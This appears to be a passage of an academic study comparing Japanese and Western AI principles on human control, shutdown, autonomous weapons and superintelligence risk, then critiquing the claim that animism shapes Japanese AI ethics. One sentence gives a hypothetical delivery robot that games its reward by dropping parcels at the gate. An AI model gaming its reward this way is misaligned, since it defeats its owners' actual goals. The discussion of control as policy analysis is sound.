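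This distinction would have helped the Japanese council in February 2019, when it rejected a clause on human intervention partly because AI could outperform people. A system that prevents aircraft collisions acts too fast for a human in the loop, but an airline can still monitor it and withdraw it from service. The final European guidelines came out ten days after Japan adopted the Social Principles.

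The OECD asked for safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and the Conference had asked developers to consider control "to the extent possible". Both requests depended on what the technology allowed. The IEEE used firmer language, saying that creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" and that operators shall have the necessary knowledge and skill. These principles do not mention a stop control, though an operator who follows them might well want one.

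### Autonomous people and autonomous machines

Western authors also used "autonomy" in two senses. The AI HLEG draft defined human autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". It listed the resulting rights: to decide whether to be subject to an AI's decisions, to know when one is dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. This is more specific than Japan's promise to respect individual autonomy, which leaves the details open. A person who refuses an automated decision could cite the European draft, though it had no legal force.

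The White House defined machine autonomy as a system's ability to work and adapt "with reduced or without human control". Its examples included cars, aircraft, financial trading, the selection of online content, and programs that find and repair their own security flaws. The council considered autonomy useful but difficult to make safe. The Asilomar Principles call for highly autonomous systems to remain aligned with human values "throughout their operation".

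The clearest gap in the Japanese documents is on autonomous weapons. The European experts warned in their draft that these weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race, but added that they might also reduce civilian harm. The experts supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on human control. The Asilomar Principles say that an arms race "should be avoided". The White House defended the autonomy already built into some American weapons, but admitted that moving away from direct human control raised legal and ethical questions. In Japan, the Conference only referred developers to international humanitarian law, and the Social Principles mention autonomous weapons once, in the footnote that appears only in Japanese.

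### Superintelligence in the Western texts

The White House described the fear that AI systems would design ever better successors until humanity lost control of its future or died out. The National Science and Technology Council concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy", reasoning that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council said the government should address present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on more distant ones.

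The argument supports measures that are worth taking anyway, such as better testing, but not those that make sense only if the danger is real, such as limiting AI capabilities or negotiating a treaty on them. The council considered only measures that both views support, so it avoided the harder choice of whether to take the others. It also thought machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within twenty years, but ten years later that forecast looks much less reliable.

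The White House planned to watch for AGI. Its experts suggested three kinds of milestone: one system that can do a wide range of loosely defined tasks, one method that replaces several separate ones, and progress on problems such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The council gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Large language models have since passed that test. The council recommended that a subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on such milestones, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that companies tell the government if a milestone was near. It also warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive. None of the main Japanese texts includes a comparable plan.

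The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, called the White House report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the US government had accepted the need for research on long-term risk. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage that compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected that the report's writers knew the comparison was too modest but did not want to alarm the public.

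The Asilomar Principles go further, saying that AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". They also require planning for catastrophic or existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster a thousand times worse than an ordinary accident counts for ten times as much as an ordinary accident that is certain to happen. MIC's 2016 panel could not weigh risks this way because it never combined likelihood and damage.

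The European experts argued similarly in their draft that some long-term scenarios might be very unlikely but that the harm might "in some instances be very high". Their examples were conscious AI, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. They wanted money for research to reduce the uncertainty. They called this part "highly controversial" and "did not reach agreement" on it, so they asked the public for advice.

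More than 500 comments on the draft as a whole had arrived by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, did not discuss the passage, although the centre studies such dangers. It recommended practical steps against misuse and failure, including teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of the hardware, skills, code and data that go into AI. It also described "robot apocalypse" stories as unhelpful.

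In the final guidelines of April 2019, the European experts shortened the passage on longer-term concerns and called for regular assessments. They moved AGI, conscious AI and superintelligence to a footnote and noted there that many people considered these ideas unrealistic. The footnote on longer-term concerns in Japan's Social Principles, which came out ten days before the final guidelines, refers to the longer passage in the December draft.

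### Did Japan ignore long-term risk?

Japanese government bodies did consider superintelligence in these years, although no Japanese text from the period contains a principle on it and the Social Principles leave out even controllability. MIC's experts listed superintelligence among their dangers six months before the White House report, the Conference kept AGI within its definition, and the Advisory Board at least discussed the subject.

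Japanese officials noticed the long-term risk from advanced AI but postponed dealing with it. The White House also gave it low priority but arranged to keep monitoring it, while the European experts recorded their disagreement about it and invited comment. Japan did less than either. Its experts named the danger several times, but nobody was assigned to monitor it. The OECD did less still, since its principles did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

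### Was the 2017 draft ahead on control?

In July 2017, Japan was the only government in this group with a separate principle of controllability and a list of ways to intervene. The Conference also considered what would happen when AI systems supervised each other. It addressed ordinary developers, whereas the White House wrote mainly for the federal government.

The claim is weaker if "ahead" means stricter. The White House had already said that people should not deploy a system they could not control, while the Conference only asked developers to "pay attention to" control. Others also did not follow Japan's lead at first. In 2019, neither the OECD nor Japan's own new texts had a separate principle of controllability.

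### Convergence by 2019

By 2019 Japanese and Western AI principles largely covered the same topics. MIC found passages on safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability in the Japanese, European and OECD texts. Japan and the European Commission even used the same term. Japan adopted principles for "human-centric AI", and ten days later the Commission issued *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on the day the final European guidelines appeared.

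The official texts of 2019 also treated the distant future in much the same way, in footnotes or short passages or not at all. This may reflect the need for agreement more than a change of mind. A text that dozens of countries or experts must accept tends to leave out whatever they dispute, and people disputed superintelligence far more than privacy.

The texts were diverging on human control, however. The European experts made oversight their first requirement and described how it could work. At almost the same time, the Japanese council removed a clause on intervention from its draft. The term "convergence" therefore fits the lists of topics but obscures a disagreement about what people should be able to do when an AI system goes wrong.

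### Governments and campaign groups

The widest gap in the table is between the Future of Life Institute and the governments, including the American one. The institute exists partly to draw attention to extreme risks from technology, and people who disagreed with its principles did not have to sign them. Ministries have to balance safety against growth and answer to companies that build AI. This difference is not one between Japan and the West, though it could easily look like one if we compared only MIC with the institute. The White House and OECD texts also have no principle on superintelligence, and no shared culture separates those two bodies from the institute.

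Attitudes to law show a more convincing national difference. Kozuka contrasts the Conference's draft with a motion in the European Parliament for civil-law rules on robots, and calls the Japanese approach "state-induced self-regulation". To help the public accept a new technology, lawmakers in some European countries have occasionally introduced strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. This has been rare in Japan, with mining and nuclear power among the exceptions. Kozuka therefore finds it unsurprising that Japan did not propose strict liability for AI. This difference explains why the Japanese texts are soft law better than it explains their content, because soft law can also include demanding advice on control.

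### Later changes to the Western texts

In July 2020 the European experts turned their guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers and companies that use AI, according to the European Commission. Companies could use it to check their own arrangements for human oversight.

In May 2024 the OECD revised its Recommendation on AI to call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that might cause undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The Conference had proposed similar shutdown and repair measures seven years earlier, and MIC and METI had put controllability back into Japan's own guidelines a month before the OECD's revision. The similarity does not prove Japanese influence, since by then many governments were worried about controlling general-purpose AI.

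The Future of Life Institute has moved further from the official texts. Its 2017 principles accepted that people might develop superintelligence under strict control, and *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution in the California Legislature, repeated that wording. In March 2023 the institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Its September 2025 statement demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. None of the government texts in this comparison, Japanese or Western, proposes such a ban.

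## Does animism explain Japanese AI ethics?

Some writers explain Japan's approach to AI by its religions. Animism is the belief that animals, plants and objects have spirits. Writers on Japan associate it mainly with Shinto, the native religion, and sometimes with Buddhism. Their argument has three steps:

1. Shinto and Buddhist traditions attribute spirit to things, including things that people make.
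2. Japanese people therefore accept robots as companions, while people in the West fear them.
3. Japanese AI ethics therefore stresses living together with machines more than controlling them.

Most defenders argue for the first two steps and leave the reader to infer the third. According to Makoto Kureha's *日本人とロボット* (2021), the American philosopher David Gunkel came close to stating it in 2018. A set of British robotics principles described robots as mere tools and made people responsible for whatever robots do. Gunkel replied that this view seems right in Western culture but not in all others, and gave Japan as his example. If he was right, rules for controlling machines might reflect Western culture as much as good engineering.

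### The case for animism

Naho Kitano, then at Waseda University in Tokyo, made the most careful version of the argument in *‘Rinri’* (2006). In her account, people first attributed spirits to the sun, mountains and trees, and later to tools. Owners in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with their name and the date of its first use, when it acquired its spirit. Some people still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, and some drivers take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success.

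A tool's spirit depends on its bond with its owner, so Kitano did not mean that robots have a will of their own, as they often do in Western science fiction. She connected this bond with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, whose two characters mean an orderly group of people and a reasonable way of doing things. Ethics in this sense is more about knowing one's place in a relationship than about individual conscience. Kitano argued that if an owner treats a robot properly, the robot should respect the owner and behave ethically in return.

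This argument connects animism with a preference for coexistence, because good behaviour would come from the relationship rather than from an off switch. But it rests on the assumption that the robot will cooperate. A delivery robot that earns points for dropping parcels at the gate will keep dropping them there however politely its owner treats it. Kitano had worked on government robot projects and found hardly any occasion to discuss ethics there. She attributed this to a belief that robots would be safe and useful and didn't see it as a bad sign, though a safety engineer might.

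The best-known popular version of the animism argument is *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, a 2018 essay in Wired by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito recalled a Japanese professor who, at a meeting in the late 1980s, showed a picture of a factory robot with a cap and a name. Workers treated the robot as a colleague. The professor contrasted them with the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in the 19th century. Ito added that Western countries had practised slavery on an industrial scale, and he wondered whether their old fear of slave revolts had become a fear of robots.

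The comparison with the Luddites is weak because Ito says the looms were eliminating their jobs. The Luddites therefore had an economic reason to smash the looms, whatever they believed about spirits. Ito also calls Shinto Japan's official religion, but Japan has had no official religion since the Allied occupation abolished state Shinto in 1945. The essay's main argument is moral, that people should respect all things and consider what rights robots deserve, "rather than just being human-centric".

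Scholars often call the attribution of spirit to technology "techno-animism". Kureha traced the term to a 1983 essay by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, and the idea to a speech that Tadao Umesao gave to industrial designers in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that as nature disappeared, the gods had moved into buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he said that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions.

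Jensen and Blok (2013), in *Techno-animism in Japan*, used the idea differently, to propose a way of studying technology. They compared Shinto with the work of Bruno Latour, a French thinker who argued that objects as well as people act in society. They hoped Shinto would help scholars see how things "enable" and enchant collective life, and they looked for techno-animist thinking in the West as well as the East. Surveys cannot refute such a proposal, but it also doesn't show that religion causes Japanese people to like robots.

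### Astro Boy

Defenders also appeal to Astro Boy, the robot hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka drew from 1951 to 1981. Anime News Network (2014) described a report in which the American roboticist Heather Knight contrasted peaceful Japanese robots such as Astro Boy with violent American ones such as the Terminator. She thought the difference was partly religious, because the spirits of Shinto "naturally want to be in harmony". Ito quotes Tezuka as saying that the Japanese accept robots easily, along with insects and rocks.

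The comics are less cheerful than this suggests. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace his son and then rejects him. Other manga have evil robots as well as good ones.

Friendly robots are also fairly new in Japan. Citing a historian's work, *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) notes that popular pictures of the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Anyone who argues that an ancient belief in spirits made robots welcome after 1951 needs to explain why it did not do so twenty years earlier. Japan's defeat in the war, its industrial growth and the popularity of Tezuka's comics are more obvious causes of such a quick change.

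### Is the tradition as old and friendly as it looks?

The anthropologist Fabio Gygi doubts that anyone can trace modern attitudes to ancient Shinto. Gygi's *Robot Companions* points out that scholars know very little about early Shinto. The picture of a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal owes much to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who wanted to reconnect national identity with an original faith. Kureha makes a similar point about nature. Historians have found that the Japanese cut down their forests on a large scale for centuries, and that the shogunate and villages had practical reasons for saving the remaining ones by rationing timber and planting trees.

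Gygi also thinks that defenders of the animism explanation misread their examples. In the early 1980s many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but they stopped once robots became common. People who believed that every robot had a spirit would have had little reason to stop. Jensen and Blok used a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as evidence of Shinto ideas, although the priest was Buddhist. One of the people behind it told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and that its services were free.

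Gygi thinks objects can seem alive in particular encounters. When one owner's Aibo, a robot dog made by Sony, pushed its head through a paper screen, the owner put it down to a mischievous personality. Sony's developers would have blamed a faulty sensor. The dog seemed most like a person when it did something nobody had asked for. A disabled visitor wept with joy because an android called Asuna kept looking at them steadily. The visitor felt comfortable because Asuna had no mind and so couldn't be secretly judging them. Gygi therefore calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", by which he means it describes what outsiders think the Japanese believe.

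Even people who sincerely believe that things have spirits need not be friendly toward them. Kureha separates attributing a soul to a thing from being kind to it, two attitudes that defenders of the animism explanation often combine. A person who hits a television for a bad picture treats it as alive and attacks it. In Japanese folklore, old tools can turn into spirits called *tsukumogami*, which sometimes take revenge on people. Someone who took these stories seriously might want more control over machines. Because animism could support either tighter or looser control, it is a poor explanation for either policy.

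### Engineers, ministries and the "robot kingdom"

Šabanović offers another explanation for the story's popularity. She argues that engineers appeal to culture to justify their designs, distinguish their work from foreign research and make the public more likely to accept it. She worked in a Japanese robotics laboratory in 2005 and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 others. Most of those who talked about culture raised the subject themselves. One professor recalled a European telling him at a conference that it was wrong to include emotion in a robot's mind. He attributed the disagreement to Japan's "strong animism idea".

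The government and industry helped present robots as part of Japanese tradition. The 2005 World Expo in Aichi displayed about a hundred robots to 22 million visitors, in line with METI's plan to make "partner robots" a growth industry. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, the organisers displayed mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867) as ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had been largely forgotten until the 1960s, when they became useful evidence that Japan did not simply copy foreign technology. Šabanović calls such links "invented traditions", a historian's term for recent practices that people present as ancient.

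Her evidence concerns robot engineers, not the lawyers, economists and officials who wrote most of the AI principles. It weakens the engineers' testimony as evidence for the animism explanation, because they had an interest in that conclusion. But it doesn't show that they were insincere, since people can believe in a tradition and profit from it.

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who has long studied Japanese robotics, is on both sides of this argument. In 2010 she wrote that Shinto was the first of two main reasons why the Japanese see robots as benign, a passage that Gygi criticises. But she writes mainly about politics. In her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she writes that robots "mirror and embody state and corporate ideologies and priorities", a line The Japan Society quotes in a review. In an interview with Daniel White, she says that roboticists, most of them men, build conventional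 ideas of male and female roles into their machines without questioning them.

Kureha retells Robertson's example of Paro, a robot seal that comforts older people. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave Paro a family register, the basic record of Japanese citizenship. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have one unless they become citizens. In Robertson's reading, Paro qualified because it had a Japanese "father", its inventor, though a defender of animism could cite the case as proof that the Japanese treat robots as kin. Kureha adds that when Robertson asked about women's work, some roboticists cut her off and called the question Western.

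### What surveys of robots show

Surveys give some support to the first step of the argument, but there is much less support for the second. Kureha cites two surveys, one comparing Japanese students with students in Britain and Ireland and the other comparing them with students in the United States. In both, the Japanese students were more likely to say that objects can have a soul or spirit.

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 467 people from seven countries using the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. Respondents rate 14 statements, such as "I would feel relaxed talking with robots", from 1 to 5. Their answers give separate scores for attitudes towards interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealing with robots. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

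| Country | People | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Americans had the most positive scores on the first two measures. The Japanese were more positive about interaction than the Germans and the Chinese, but had the most negative score on emotions. That low score fits poorly with the animism claim, because people who sense a spirit in a robot should be fairly comfortable with its emotions.

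The study found no statistically significant difference between Japanese and American participants on any of the three scores, although writers sometimes cite it as showing that Japanese people like robots less than Americans do. On emotions, only the gap between Japan and Germany was significant, and only barely. The sample was also unusual, since nearly half of the participants, including 81 of the 135 Japanese, came from online groups for Aibo fans, and most of the others came from universities. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), an earlier comparison of Dutch, Chinese and Japanese participants, had also found the Japanese less positive than expected.

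Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes toward Robots*, warned that earlier surveys often relied on people who had chosen to be near robots, such as visitors to exhibitions. The research behind this thesis compared the staff of one Japanese and one American university, and appeared in print in 2009. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used two kinds of measure:

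- Explicit measures asked people directly how pleasant or threatening they found robots and human beings.
- Implicit measures timed how quickly people sorted words and pictures into pairs of categories. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key probably associates the two.

The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots than the American staff did. Yet on the implicit measures, both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots. The American staff did this even though they had said people were more threatening than robots.

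Kureha reads the results as showing that Japanese participants were more positive about robots when asked directly, but that the two groups did not differ on the implicit test. MacDorman and colleagues suggested that people may want to seem fonder of robots than they are. If so, the survey may have measured Japan's reputation as a robot-loving country, which Japanese people know about. Kureha also cautions that professors are not typical of either country and that psychologists disagree about how much the implicit test reveals.

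Other studies that Kureha reviews had similar results. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues found in 2008 that Korean and American students had strong positive and negative images of robots, while Japanese students had neither. In 2014 Kerstin Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students equally positive. The Japanese did like humanlike robots better, as they also did in a later comparison with Britain. This is the best survey evidence for a cultural difference, but animism doesn't explain it well, because animism should apply to all objects, not especially to those that look human. In another study, Americans were more comfortable than Japanese people with humanlike robots.

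Kanya (2024) compared Austria with Japan in *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* and could not confirm that Japan was the more robot-friendly country.

### Attitudes to AI

Robots are only part of the subject, because most AI has no body. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with fewer than a third of Japanese people and about one in six South Koreans. South Korea has no Shinto tradition of its own and has more Christians than Buddhists, so something other than Japanese religion must be able to keep concern about AI low.

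Low concern about AI also doesn't imply affection for it. In MIC's 2016 survey of workers, nearly half of the Japanese respondents neither favoured nor opposed AI at their workplace. Researchers could test the animism explanation directly by comparing people within Japan. If it is right, those who believe that objects have spirits should be more willing to live with AI, and less interested in ways of stopping it, than those who don't.

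### Looking for spirits in the government texts

None of the principles in the Draft R&D Guidelines, the Social Principles or the Utilization Guidelines attributes a spirit to AI, treats it as kin or gives it rights. When the experts discussed similar ideas, they usually saw a danger, such as stray robots demanding the vote or users growing too attached to a conversational program. The Conference advised people not to treat AI like a human being, and the council behind the Social Principles called AI a tool, a view that Gunkel considered Western.

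Kitano predicted in 2006 that official rules for robots "will not state the animistic point of view", and expected only that acceptance of robots would make the rules easier to prepare. The lack of religious language in the texts therefore doesn't refute her version, but it does count against the stronger claim that animism shaped what the rules say. A defender of that claim could answer that MIC was writing for the G7 and the OECD, where an appeal to Shinto would have persuaded nobody. That is plausible, but texts that show no religious influence can't be used as evidence for it.

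The phrase most likely to carry a hidden religious meaning is "in harmony with AI networks", which appears in the first basic philosophy of the 2017 draft and in the definition of the Wisdom Network Society. The original Japanese uses 共生 (*kyōsei*), which literally means "living together" and is also the biological term for symbiosis. Kureha thinks that using this word for machines suggests they are alive.

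But *kyōsei* is also a standard word in Japanese administration. In 2006 MIC issued a plan for "multicultural *kyōsei*", which covered services for foreign residents such as language help and housing. The Cabinet Office has used the word for policies on disability, ageing and young people. In these documents it means that different groups should get along and nobody should be left out, and it sounds less spiritual than the English translation, "harmony". The 2017 draft uses it in much the same way, since the sentence goes on to say that everyone should share in the benefits and that society should be human-centred.

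The term "human-centric" is even harder to reconcile with animism. Ito rejected a merely human-centric view in July 2018, two months after the government convened a council with "human-centric" in its name. Haruo Takeda's objection to the term was close to Ito's view, but the council kept it.

The best example for those who think animism explains Japanese AI ethics is the council's decision in February 2019 to reject the clause on human intervention. Hiroshi Nakagawa's description of people working with a wider system sounds like a choice of coexistence over control. But other members gave reasons based on performance, which an American engineer could also have given.

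Japan's AI principles also changed too quickly for a cultural explanation, since religious traditions rarely change that fast. The demand for controllability weakened in 2017, was missing from the Social Principles in 2019 and later returned in the merged guidelines for business.

Some scholars still hope for a robot ethics with Japanese roots. Murakami (2025), in *&lt;Kijin Ba&gt;'s &lt;Rinri&gt; and Social Responsibility*, calls for one based on *rinri* and says nobody has yet done the necessary research. If that is right, *rinri* is unlikely to have guided the official principles of 2017 and 2019.

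### Rival explanations

The shortage of workers explains much of the official enthusiasm for AI without reference to religion. In *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots* (2018), Arisa Ema of the Advisory Board recalled the familiar phrase "AI and robots will solve our social problems" and objected that they also create new ones. The shortage is also political, because robots can seem an alternative to immigration. Some of Šabanović's interviewees preferred robots to immigrants, saying that foreigners made people nervous. Gygi connects the story of the friendly Japanese robot with Shinzo Abe's opposition to immigration and his promise of 2.39 billion yen for care robots.

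Employment practices may explain why Japanese factory workers accepted robots. MacDorman and colleagues point out that large Japanese companies usually retrained workers whom robots replaced, whereas American companies more often dismissed them. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resent a robot, whether or not they believe it has a spirit. Unlike animism, this explanation predicts that resistance to automation should grow if lifetime employment declines, a possibility Kureha raises.

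Industrial interests explain some of the principles' wording. According to Kitano, METI had expected the robot industry to reach 6.2 trillion yen by 2025, and companies had many seats on the councils. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, describes how promoters of care robots present them as already safe and reliable, often without considering the people who will use them. Foreign companies also wanted flexible rules, so Shinto is not needed to explain that preference. The software group BSA, for example, asked the council for softer duties, as Japanese businesses did.

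Business interests do not explain everything, however. On human intervention, JEITA asked for more control than the experts were willing to recommend.

Administrative habit explains the form of the texts better than the other theories do. MIC, as a telecommunications ministry, wrote about connected machines and followed the OECD's model. The Cabinet Office had to prepare all of society for AI, and wrote more about education and less about shutdown. The two bodies shared a national culture and many experts, but they treated control differently in their documents.

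Animism may still have had a smaller influence. It may help explain why Japanese laboratories put so much effort into humanlike robots, or why people hold funerals for broken Aibos. It also gives industry attractive language, such as the motto of Japan's Robot Friendly Society, "Living with robots, life with robots" (quoted in Gray 2026). But these examples all involve robots that people can see and touch, while most of the systems covered by the government's AI principles have no physical form of this kind.
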